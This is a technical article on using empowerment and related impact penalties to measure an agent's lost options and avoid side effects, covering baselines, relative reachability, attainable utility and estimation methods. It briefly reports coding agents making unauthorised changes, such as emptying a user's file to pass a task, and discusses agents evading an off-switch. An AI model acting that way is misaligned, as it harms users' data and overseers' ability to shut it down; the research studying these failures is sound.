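# Empowerment estimates as a measure of an agent's future options

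## The side-effect problem and the cost of listing goals

In AI safety research, a side effect is a disruption of the environment that an agent's task did not require. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give two examples in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. In the first, a robot has to get from one point to another quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. Breaking the vase is a side effect, because a slightly longer route would have left it whole. In the second, a robot has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs, so a safety measure that stopped it from breaking them would be useless. The test for a side effect is whether the robot could have done its job some other way, not whether the action is irreversible, since both robots do something irreversible.

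Much of the work on side effects tries to measure how far an agent's actions have reduced what can still happen afterwards. If an agent breaks a vase, for example, nobody can put flowers in it later. One candidate measure is empowerment, which uses information theory to measure how much an agent's actions can influence its future states. Its appeal is that it doesn't need a list of states or goals, as the better-known candidates do.

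### Disruptions nobody wrote down

The vase example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. Its designer could subtract some reward for hitting the vase. But the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can identify every disruption in advance and set a penalty for it. A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the others, so an agent that maximises it may cause major damage for a tiny advantage. Amodei and colleagues had two reasons to look for a general remedy. Side effects should be bad on average, since they push the world away from a status quo that may reflect what people want. They are also similar across tasks, so that a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both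 avoid knocking over furniture.

Present-day coding agents also cause harmful side effects. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to append one file to another and renumber the lines, using a script that would not append the same content again on a second run. The agent met that last condition by emptying the source file, so the merged file was correct but the user's other file was blank. On 150 tasks of this sort, frontier agents completed 95% on average, but only 37% without causing the harm being tested for. These rates do not estimate everyday behaviour, because Chen, Wei and colleagues searched for small rewordings that led weaker agents to cause harm and kept the ones that worked. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a lower rate of side effects for 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, also designed around traps. Of the runs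 that met the user's goal, 12.8% also made changes the user had not authorised. Excluding tasks with ambiguous instructions, the share was 4.1%.

The first benchmark detects the damage with a harm test written for each task, and the second with a list of permitted changes for each task. This is workable for a few hundred test cases, but an agent in ordinary use meets tasks for which nobody has written either.

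### Reward minus a penalty

The formal work mostly uses a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. It has a set of states $S$, each describing the world at one moment; a set of actions $A$; a transition function $p$, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action; a reward function $r$; and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what comes next, so earlier history can be ignored. A reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, so distant rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its original value. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The side-effect literature usually adds a "no-op", an action that amounts to doing nothing.

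In the vase example, the state records where the robot is and whether the vase is whole. The problem is that the reward depends only on the robot's arrival and leaves out the vase's condition.

One could forbid the robot ever to do anything it cannot undo. Such a constraint would also forbid the omelette, however much anyone wanted it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore use a penalty, which a large enough reward can outweigh. At each step the agent receives

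$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

where $s_{t+1}$ is the state the agent has brought about, $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state to compare it with, $d$ measures the deviation between the two, and $\beta$ sets how much deviation matters relative to the task. Suppose that arriving earns 50 points, each step costs 1, and the way round the vase is two steps longer. Any total penalty above 2 makes the detour worthwhile. If the omelette also earns 50, the cook will go on breaking eggs as long as the total penalty for the eggs stays under 50.

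That leaves a wide range of workable values for $\beta$ in the example, but a designer cannot count on having one. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses the usual procedure, which is to start with a high value and lower it until the agent does something useful. If the useful range is narrow, a single reduction can turn an agent that does nothing into one that does damage.

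### Three baselines

The obvious baseline is the starting state, $s'_t = s_0$, meaning the world as it was when the agent began. Amodei and colleagues had already seen that with this baseline the agent would resist every change, including natural ones and those made by other people. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten it, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt first. This is called interference, where an agent keeps its penalty low by stopping changes it did not cause.

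The inaction baseline, written $s_t^{(0)}$, is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. But this baseline causes a problem when the task is to prevent something. For example, a robot might earn a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The robot can collect its reward and then lower its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting.

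*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, $s_t^{(t-1)}$, to remove that incentive. This baseline is the state that would have followed the previous one if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. Each action then incurs its penalty only once, when the agent takes it, so the robot isn't penalized again later for the rescued vase. But comparing only the current state with this baseline misses delayed effects. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it lands, it would have smashed even if the robot had done nothing just before. An inaction rollout fixes this by using a model to simulate doing nothing from both the actual state and the baseline state, and basing the penalty on the difference between the two futures.

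Rollouts leave the choice of baseline unsettled. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give the example of an agent that must open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. The broken vase then becomes part of the default outcome, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend the older inaction baseline. Lindner and colleagues think neither baseline is adequate, because closing the door is desirable offsetting and putting the rescued vase back is not, yet the existing baselines either permit both or reward neither. They add that doing nothing may be dangerous, as it is for an agent driving a car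 on a highway. The stepwise baseline nonetheless performed well in the early gridworlds, which are toy environments made of a few squares.

### Two measures of lost options

With a baseline in hand, the designer still has to choose $d$. The simplest choice is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

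where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount of its own. A state close by scores near 1 and an unreachable one scores 0. With $\gamma_r = 1$ distance stops mattering, and $R$ is the best achievable chance of ever arriving. A penalty of $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$ hits its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. An agent that has to break eggs anyway then has no reason to be careful with the rest of the kitchen.

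Relative reachability repairs this by looking at every state:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

This is the average loss, compared with the baseline, in the agent's ability to reach each state, with gains counted as zero.

Suppose $\gamma_r = 1$ and the robot is in a room of ten squares with one vase. There are twenty states, because the robot can be in any of ten positions with the vase whole or broken. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all twenty. After breaking it, the robot can reach only the ten in which the vase is broken, so the penalty is 10/20, or 0.5. With two vases there are forty states. Breaking one puts twenty out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5 again, and breaking both puts thirty out of reach, for a penalty of 0.75. The second broken vase therefore adds 0.25, half as much as the first.

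Attainable utility starts from a different worry. Turner and colleagues assume that designers will sometimes specify the wrong reward and correct it later. Correction comes too late if a factory robot has meanwhile wrecked the equipment. The agent should therefore preserve its ability to pursue the correct reward, which nobody has written down yet, and it does this indirectly, by preserving its ability to pursue a set of other rewards. Let $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ be the best discounted return the agent could obtain under auxiliary reward $R_i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and acted optimally for $R_i$ from then on. With $\varnothing$ for the no-op, the penalty is

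$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i} \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

The formula gives the total change in what the agent could achieve under the auxiliary rewards if it takes this action instead of the no-op. It includes the stepwise baseline.

Since the size of a reward function is arbitrary, Turner and colleagues divide by a scaling term, typically $\text{Scale}(s) = \sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$, and subtract the result from the task reward:

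$$r(s,a) - \lambda \cdot \text{Penalty}(s,a) \,/\, \text{Scale}(s)$$

Here $\lambda$ plays the same role as $\beta$, and dividing by the scale makes it roughly interpretable. In the test environments, reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer earn any auxiliary reward and the penalty for that step equals the scale. The agent's net reward for finishing is therefore $1 - \lambda$, and when $\lambda$ is above 1, the agent never finishes.

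The absolute value signs mean that the penalty also applies when the agent becomes more capable. Turner and colleagues chose this with shutdown in mind. An agent that evades its off-switch has higher attainable utility than if it were switched off, and a penalty on losses alone would not count this gain. Otherwise, the two measures are closely related. If the auxiliary set contains one reward per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and only decreases count, attainable utility becomes relative reachability.

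### What each measure has to enumerate

Relative reachability requires $R$ for every pair of states. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, each observed move triggered an update for every pair of states that the move might connect. The number of pairs grows as the square of the number of states, which itself grows exponentially with the number of objects. The ten-square room has 400 ordered pairs with one vase and about 105 million with ten. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact measure is "not tractable for environments more complex than gridworlds". They also relied on a perfect simulator to compute the baseline. They suggest using a set of representative states instead, along with policies that the agent has learned for reaching them.

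Their later future-task method still averages over all states as goals, but it estimates the values with one neural network that takes the goal as an input. The agent earns an auxiliary reward for its ability to complete a possible next task, and Krakovna and colleagues let that task be "reach state $g$", with every state $g$ equally likely. In a deterministic world with the inaction baseline, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

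Attainable utility requires someone to supply the auxiliary rewards, and the agent has to learn a separate value function for each. Turner and colleagues drew the rewards at random, thirty by default, and found that five were enough in their gridworlds. In a large environment, learning value functions for random rewards over raw observations would take far too much experience. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, therefore used a single learned reward in SafeLife, a game with billions of states built on Conway's Game of Life. Their agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps. They then trained an encoder on its observations to compress each one into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. Learning the value function for that reward took another million steps, out of five million in most runs. On the task with the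 most random change, the agent caused 39% as many side effects as an unpenalised agent and earned slightly more reward. On another task, the penalty reduced side effects by only a quarter.

The computation that attainable utility requires is a weaker objection than it looked in 2019, but the choice of rewards remains a problem. Lindner and colleagues object that both attainable utility and the future-task method still require someone to specify the tasks the agent might later want to achieve. A random or learned reward spares the designer that choice, but then protection against side effects depends on luck or on a regularity in the world. Turner and colleagues suspect there is such a regularity. Their hypothesis is that destroying things lowers the best achievable return under most rewards, so almost any one of them will register the loss. However, four or eight auxiliary rewards did not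 repeat the improvement that larger sets had brought in the gridworlds.

Empowerment would replace the list with one number per state, the largest amount of information that the agent's actions can carry into its later states. In a discrete, deterministic world, this is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach, as Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) note in *The Geometry of Empowerment*. If the robot in the room with one vase has enough time to walk anywhere, its empowerment is $\log_2 20$ (about 4.3 bits) while the vase is whole and $\log_2 10$ (about 3.3 bits) once it is broken, a loss of one bit. The calculation needs no reward function or named goal, although the description of the state must still include the vase. Where there are too many states to count, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, have the agent learn a set of skills. The number of different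 skills it can carry out from a state gives a lower bound on its empowerment there.

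## What empowerment measures and how it is calculated exactly

In the ten-square room, each move had one certain outcome, so counting the states the robot could reach was enough to find its empowerment. Real actions sometimes fail, and then counting is not enough. The general definition comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to study communication over unreliable lines. It treats the agent's actions as the message sent and the state that follows as the message received. Empowerment is the most information the agent could send this way.

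### Mutual information and channel capacity

The entropy of a variable $X$ measures how uncertain its value is, in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times out of ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. The conditional entropy $H(Y|X)$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains after one has learned $X$. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

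$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$$

Suppose $X$ is the position of a light switch, set by a fair coin toss, and $Y$ is whether the lamp is on. If the switch fully controls the lamp, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamp before one looks at the switch and none afterwards, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the wire is cut, the switch's position gives no information about the lamp, so the mutual information is 0.

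The result also depends on how people use the switch. If someone leaves it on 99 days out of 100, the mutual information drops to 0.08 bits, although the switch works as well as before. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the best possible pattern of use:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

The channel is the table of probabilities $p(y|x)$ that connects each input to each output, and the capacity depends only on that table.

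### From a channel to an agent

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, applied channel capacity to an agent's actions. They wanted a utility function for animals and robots that would not have to be redesigned for every new task. They noticed that many things animals and people strive for amount to having options. Money lets a person do more things, high status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and good players of the board game Othello try to keep many moves available. Their rule of thumb was "everything else being equal, keep your options open". Empowerment was therefore originally meant as a quantity for an agent to increase, and using its loss as a warning sign is a different application.

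Let $A^n = (A_t, \ldots, A_{t+n-1})$ be a sequence of $n$ actions and $S_{t+n}$ the state that the agent senses afterwards. The $n$-step empowerment of a state $s$ is

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid S_t = s)$$

The number of steps $n$ is the horizon. The maximum is over every probability distribution the agent could use to choose among the possible sequences, so how it actually chooses does not affect the value.

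The probabilities have to describe what happens when the agent intervenes, because records of past behaviour can mislead. If an agent takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is bad, its umbrella predicts wet streets very well, but the agent has no control over the rain. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) therefore require, in their review of the field, *Empowerment*, that the action and the outcome have no common cause.

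Empowerment also depends on whether the calculation takes the starting state into account. If a light switch is wired in reverse in half of all houses, then averaged over houses, flipping it up turns the lamp on half the time, and so does flipping it down, so the switch's capacity is 0. In any particular house, its capacity is 1 bit. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, tested a similar case with a Sony robot dog that tilted its head at random and measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. They repeatedly put a book in front of the dog and took it away. The effect of a given tilt on the reading depended on whether the book was there, so empowerment was higher when the calculation included that information. A side-effect measure needs empowerment calculated for a particular state, because it has to compare one state with another.

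### Counting options in a grid

Suppose an agent on a large open grid can move in four directions or stay where it is. With a horizon of two, it has 25 action sequences, which lead to 13 different cells. Each sequence has one outcome, so $H(S|A)$ is zero and the mutual information equals the entropy of the final cell. This entropy is highest when all 13 cells are equally likely, so the agent's empowerment is $\log_2 13$, or 3.70 bits. In a corner, the agent can reach only six cells, so its empowerment is $\log_2 6$, or 2.58 bits. In a sealed cell, every sequence ends in the same place, so the agent's empowerment is 0.

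Maximizing over action distributions matters even here. Five of the 25 sequences end where they started, while only one leads to the cell two steps north. An agent that chooses sequences uniformly at random therefore ends up near its starting cell too often, and the mutual information is only 3.54 bits. To reach 3.70 bits, it must choose the redundant sequences less often.

Empowerment can be much higher than the mutual information calculated with uniform action choices. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 have the same result and one has a different result. With uniform choices the mutual information is close to zero, but the agent has two options, so its empowerment is 1 bit. The paper also describes a world of three states, one of which is a trap. From a neighbouring state, the agent has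 two distinct options at every horizon from one step to five. But most of the longer action sequences end in the trap, so with uniform choices the apparent number of options falls from 2 to 1.14. A measure based on random behaviour would exaggerate the effect of a danger that the agent can easily avoid.

### What noise does to the count

Suppose the light switch misfires 10% of the time, whichever way the agent sets it. Both outcomes are still possible. If the agent uses each setting equally often, the lamp's entropy is 1 bit, but knowing the setting still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the lamp. The agent's empowerment is the difference, 0.53 bits.

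Jung and colleagues describe empowerment as the logarithm of the effective number of states that the agent can bring about. For the faulty switch this number is $2^{0.53}$, or about 1.4, compared with 2 for a reliable switch. At a misfire rate of 50%, the number falls to 1. If the switch misfires every time, empowerment is back to one full bit, because the agent can choose the opposite setting.

Noise lowers empowerment even when it makes no outcome impossible. Two independent switches that each misfire 10% of the time provide 1.06 bits together, barely more than one reliable switch. If a robot damages a machine so that its controls become unreliable, the robot's empowerment falls even though it can still reach every setting of the machine.

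### Fixed sequences and reactive policies

The definition so far is open-loop, meaning the agent fixes its whole action sequence in advance and carries it out regardless of what happens. In a deterministic world, this doesn't reduce empowerment, because the agent can predict everything it would have seen along the way. In a noisy world, it can reduce empowerment a great deal. Suppose a lamp comes on or stays off with equal probability in the first step, and the agent can flip it or leave it alone in the second. If the agent has to decide beforehand, its open-loop empowerment is 0 bits, because the lamp ends up on half the time whatever it decides. An agent that can look first can choose whether the lamp ends up on or off, so its closed-loop empowerment is 1 bit.

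Most of the early work nevertheless used open-loop sequences, because the calculation can then treat each one as a single action. Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios, though they mention an example by Philippe Capdepuy in which it raised empowerment. Open-loop empowerment may leave out options available to an agent that responds to feedback.

Recent work mostly uses closed-loop definitions. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues replace the action sequence with a skill, which is a policy selected by a code $z$. They also replace the fixed horizon with a random stopping time, where the chance of stopping after $t$ steps is $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the average horizon is 99 steps. Writing $S_+$ for the state at that time, they define

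$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi, s) = I^{\pi}(Z; S_+ \mid S_0 = s), \qquad \mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi, s)$$

Effective empowerment is the control that a particular set of skills $\pi$ exerts from a given state when the agent picks codes uniformly at random. Potential empowerment is the most control that any set of skills could exert from that state. Ji and colleagues trace the distinction to Capdepuy and note that later authors have often blurred it.

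Suppose an agent has access to a working switch, but none of its skills use it. Its effective empowerment is 0 and its potential empowerment is 1 bit. Removing the switch lowers the agent's potential empowerment but not its effective empowerment. Potential empowerment is the relevant measure for side effects, because a broken object is a loss even if the agent had never learned to use it. However, effective empowerment is the one we can measure directly from a trained agent.

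### How far ahead, and what the agent senses

On an open grid, an agent can reach $2n^2 + 2n + 1$ cells within $n$ steps. Empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of that number, so it grows slowly with the horizon, from 2.32 bits at one step to 5.93 at five and 7.79 at ten. Walls make it vary from place to place. Klyubin and colleagues computed it for every cell of a 100-cell maze. At one step, it was 1 bit at a dead end and 2.32 bits at an open junction. At five steps, it ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or 11 to 46 reachable cells.

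If the horizon is too short, empowerment leaves out anything the agent cannot affect in that many steps. For example, a movable box or a vase six cells away adds nothing to five-step empowerment. If the horizon is long enough for the agent to walk anywhere in the maze, every cell has the same empowerment, $\log_2 100$. Salge and colleagues consider this a problem because an agent that seeks empowerment then has no reason to prefer one cell to another. They call it the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods too powerful to find any structure in the world. For a side-effect measure, the uniformity is an advantage, because walking across the room doesn't change empowerment but breaking a vase does, wherever the agent stands.

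Empowerment also depends on which variables count as the agent's state. In another of their experiments, Klyubin and colleagues put a box on an open grid and varied two things, whether the agent could push the box and whether it could sense the box's position. They obtained these values for five-step empowerment:

| | Agent does not sense the box | Agent senses the box |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.86 to 5.93 bits |
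| Pushable box | 5.93 bits everywhere | 5.93 to 7.79 bits |

A fixed box blocks some paths, so an agent next to it can reach slightly fewer cells. Sensing the box makes no difference, because its position never changes. A pushable box blocks nothing. An agent that senses it can end up in the same cell with the box in different places, so the best starting position offers about 221 distinguishable outcomes instead of 61. An agent that does not sense the box cannot tell these extra outcomes apart, so they do not add to its options. Likewise, a vase that the agent cannot sense does not affect its empowerment, unless breaking the vase changes something the agent does sense.

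Adding more of what an agent senses to its state can make empowerment less useful, because the extra variables can hide a loss of options. A companion paper, *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005), considers a person who turns the page of a book with the left hand or the right. If the state consists of the visible page, the two actions have the same result. The person seems to have more control if the state also includes the feeling in each hand, because the results then differ. Salge and colleagues consider the extreme case of an agent that senses every action it has taken. Each sequence of actions then leads to a different state, so with five actions and ten steps the agent would have 23.2 bits of empowerment everywhere, regardless of what it had broken.

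### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

In a noisy world there is usually no formula for the best distribution over actions. The standard method for finding it is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut published separately in 1972. It starts from a guess and repeatedly shifts probability towards the actions whose outcome distributions differ most from the average under the current guess. For a state $s$ with $N$ possible action sequences $a_1, \ldots, a_N$, the algorithm runs as follows.

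1. Give each sequence the same probability, $p(a_v) = 1/N$. Any starting distribution will do as long as no sequence has probability zero, because the updates multiply and can never bring a zero back up.
2. Work out how likely each outcome is overall: $q(s') = \sum_v p(a_v)\, p(s'|s,a_v)$.
3. For each sequence, compute how far its own outcomes differ from that average: $d_v = \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a_v) \log_2 \frac{p(s'|s,a_v)}{q(s')}$.
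4. The current estimate of empowerment is the average of these values, $\sum_v p(a_v)\, d_v$.
5. Multiply each $p(a_v)$ by $2^{d_v}$, then divide them all by their sum so that they add up to 1.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop when the estimate barely changes.

On the open grid with a horizon of two, the first estimate is 3.54 bits, the value for uniform choices. The middle cell has an overall probability of 5/25, so each sequence that ends there has $d_v = \log_2 5$. The sequence that goes two steps north has $d_v = \log_2 25$. Step 5 therefore multiplies the probability of each sequence ending in the middle cell by 5, and that of the sequence going two steps north by 25. After normalising, each of the 13 cells has a probability of 1/13, so the algorithm reaches the answer in one update.

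The algorithm takes longer when there is noise. Suppose that turning a switch off always works, but turning it on works only half the time. The algorithm starts with both actions at 50% and estimates 0.311 bits. The "off" action has $d = 0.415$ and the "on" action has $d = 0.208$, so the first update raises the probability of "off" to 53.6%. The next estimate is 0.317 bits. The algorithm settles at 60% "off" and 0.322 bits, where both actions have the same $d$. At any stage, the largest $d_v$ is an upper bound on the true capacity and the current estimate is a lower bound, so the estimate is off by at most the difference between them.

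For a finite channel with known probabilities, the algorithm can approximate the exact value to any desired precision. It is difficult to use when the probabilities are unknown or there are many sequences.

### How the cost grows

With $k$ actions and a horizon of $n$ steps, there are $k^n$ possible action sequences. An agent with five actions has 25 sequences over two steps and about 9.8 million over ten. With 17 actions, it has about 2 trillion over ten steps. Each sequence needs its own probability and distribution of outcomes.

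That calculation covers only one starting state, and comparing states requires repeating it for many of them. Even this small room of ten squares with ten vases has 10,240 states. With five actions and sequences of ten steps, covering every state would mean evaluating about 100 billion combinations of state and action sequence.

In a deterministic world, a program can avoid most of this work by keeping only the set of distinct states reached after each step, without storing the action sequences that led there. The full calculation is needed when actions have uncertain outcomes, because empowerment then differs from a simple count of reachable states.

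Several early methods reduced the number of sequences. Jung and colleagues held each action for several steps of the simulation, so a short sequence covered more time. Salge and colleagues describe impoverished empowerment, a method by Tom Anthony and colleagues. It keeps only the sequences that contribute most to empowerment, extends them from the states where they end, and repeats the selection. According to Jung and colleagues, this lengthens the horizon more than tenfold for a similar amount of computation. Both methods may miss an option that depends on an unusual combination of actions.

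### Shortcuts for continuous systems

A robot's positions and speeds are continuous. If it can set a joint to any angle and sense that angle exactly, the digits of that one number can carry unlimited information, so the robot's empowerment is infinite. The calculation gives a meaningful answer only if there is some noise.

One could divide the continuous range into bins and use the discrete method. Klyubin and colleagues did this in 2008 for a pole hinged to a cart. The agent could push the cart left or right at each of ten steps, which gave 1,024 possible sequences, and the researchers sorted the pole's final angle into 101 bins. Empowerment dropped to zero once the pole leaned too far to recover. An agent that always moved to the next state with the highest empowerment kept the pole balanced without being given that task. But binning can create false differences in empowerment. Salge and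 colleagues give the example of an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, with positions rounded to whole numbers. It seems more empowered at 1.5 than at 1.0, because it can reach a different bin from 1.5 but not from 1.0.

Jung and colleagues avoided bins by assuming that each action sequence leads to a Gaussian distribution of outcomes, a bell curve around a predicted state. They ran the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm on random samples from those distributions, computing for each sample how likely every other sequence was to produce it. With 125 sequences and 200 samples each, as in their pendulum test, one iteration requires about 3 million of these likelihoods. This count grows with the square of the number of sequences, so 9.8 million sequences would require about 19 quadrillion. Salge and colleagues noted that all the applications had to run offline, which ruled the method out for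 robots.

The tests went well. In one, a pendulum hung from a motor too weak to lift it in one swing. By seeking empowerment, the agent swung it back and forth until it stood upright and then kept it there, nearly as directly as a controller optimised for that task. The agent also kept a simulated bicycle upright from a wide range of starting positions. The bicycle's fall is the closest thing in these tests to a side effect, because afterwards no action makes any difference and empowerment stays at zero. In the hardest test, a two-link robot had to swing up into a handstand, and one of its three actions was a ready-made balancing controller.

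Jung and colleagues had to choose the amount of noise by trial and error. With too little noise, every action sequence has a distinct outcome and all states have the maximum empowerment, while too much makes the outcomes hard to tell apart and empowerment falls towards zero everywhere.

Salge and colleagues describe a faster method that also assumes the outcome to be a linear function of the actions, at least close to the current state:

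$$S = G(s)\,A + \eta$$

Here $A$ is the sequence of actions written as a list of numbers, $\eta$ is Gaussian noise, and $G(s)$ is a matrix that gives the effect of each action on each part of the outcome. The agent has a limited average power $P$, since it could otherwise drown out any noise by acting with unlimited force. A standard operation, the singular value decomposition, splits the matrix into independent directions of influence with strengths $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$. If the noise has variance 1 in every direction, empowerment is

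$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{\sum_i p_i \le P} \; \frac{1}{2} \sum_i \log_2\left(1 + \sigma_i^2\, p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the power that goes into direction $i$. (Salge and colleagues print $\sigma_i$ without the square, but the standard formula for singular values has it.) The best allocation is called water-filling. Power goes first to the strongest direction, until a little more there would gain no more than it would in the next strongest, and from then on the two share it. No search over sequences is necessary, so the whole calculation is quick.

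The power limit can change which of two states has more empowerment. Suppose one state has a single direction with $\sigma^2 = 4$, and another has two directions with $\sigma^2 = 2.5$ each. With $P = 0.5$, the first state has 0.79 bits of empowerment and the second has 0.70. With $P = 2$, the first has 1.58 and the second has 1.81. Salge and colleagues found such a reversal in the pendulum. The agent swung the pendulum upright when the motor was weak, but could leave it at the bottom when the motor was strong enough to reach everywhere from there. Adjusting $P$ could therefore change the sign of a penalty based on this method, even for the same action.

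The linearity assumption is a more serious problem for side effects. Salge and colleagues point out that the method blurs sudden changes in what an agent can do, such as when it comes within reach of a box it can push. A vase breaking is also a sudden change, so a linear approximation around the current state may barely capture it.

The fast method still needed someone to supply the matrix. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) uses a neural network to learn it from experience. The method, Latent-GCE, compresses observations and action sequences into short lists of numbers. It trains the compression so that the linear equation holds as well as possible between those lists, while the original data remain recoverable from them. The formula then gives the capacity of the learned channel. The formula is exact only for that channel, so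 any error in the fit carries over into the estimate, although Zhao and colleagues call the estimator unbiased.

Latent-GCE and two earlier methods that train networks to raise a lower bound on mutual information all learned to keep a ball in the middle of a box, where it has the most room to move. Only Latent-GCE consistently balanced a pendulum. It also balanced the pendulum from images of 64 by 64 pixels, and kept a simulated one-legged robot standing with a horizon of 64 steps.

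In another test, an agent had to reach a goal through a short, narrow tunnel or a longer, wider one. Zhao and colleagues added empowerment, multiplied by a weight $\beta$, to its reward for reaching the goal. As they raised $\beta$, the agent came to prefer the wide tunnel, where it had more room to move. The agent was trading off its task against its options, as it would under a side-effect penalty, but there was nothing in either tunnel that it could damage.

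These systems had few moving parts, and the action sequences were still open-loop. Ji and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they knew of no earlier work that maximised potential empowerment at scale in high-dimensional continuous settings. Most methods that had reached such settings used effective empowerment instead.

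## Lower bounds that a neural network can learn

The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm needs the probability of each outcome after each action sequence. An agent with a camera can't tabulate these probabilities, because even a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has $2^{400}$ possible values. But it can take actions and train a neural network to infer each action from the images before and after. If the network does this well, the action must have had a visible effect. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, used this idea to estimate empowerment from pixels.

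Barber and Agakov published the inequality behind this lower bound in *The IM Algorithm* in 2003, for noisy communication channels such as a base station receiving several mobile phones at once. In their problem, the distribution of messages is given and the engineer adjusts the channel, whereas in empowerment the environment fixes the channel and the agent looks for the best distribution of actions.

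### Inferring the action from the outcome

Let $a$ be an action, or a sequence of actions, that takes the agent from state $s$ to state $s'$. The agent draws $a$ from a distribution $\omega(a|s)$, which Mohamed and Rezende call the source. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so one can start from the outcome and work back to the action:

$$I(A;S'|s) = H(A|s) - H(A|S',s)$$

Writing out both entropies gives a single average:

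$$I(A;S'|s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(a|s',s)}{\omega(a|s)}\right]$$

The average runs over the actions that the source produces and the outcomes that follow. The agent knows $\omega$ because it chooses its own source, but it does not know the posterior $p(a|s',s)$, the probability that it took action $a$ given that it started in $s$ and ended in $s'$. To compute the posterior with Bayes' rule, it would need the probability of reaching $s'$ by every other action it might have taken.

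A neural network called the decoder therefore supplies an approximation, $q(a|s',s)$. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ inside the logarithm changes nothing:

$$\log_2 \frac{p(a|s',s)}{\omega(a|s)} = \log_2 \frac{q(a|s',s)}{\omega(a|s)} + \log_2 \frac{p(a|s',s)}{q(a|s',s)}$$

Averaging both sides gives

$$I(A;S'|s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{q(a|s',s)}{\omega(a|s)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot|s',s)\,\|\,q(\cdot|s',s)\big)\Big]$$

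The last term is an average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\log_2\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Dropping it leaves a variational lower bound:

$$I(A;S'|s) \;\ge\; \hat{I} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(a|s',s) - \log_2 \omega(a|s)\big]$$

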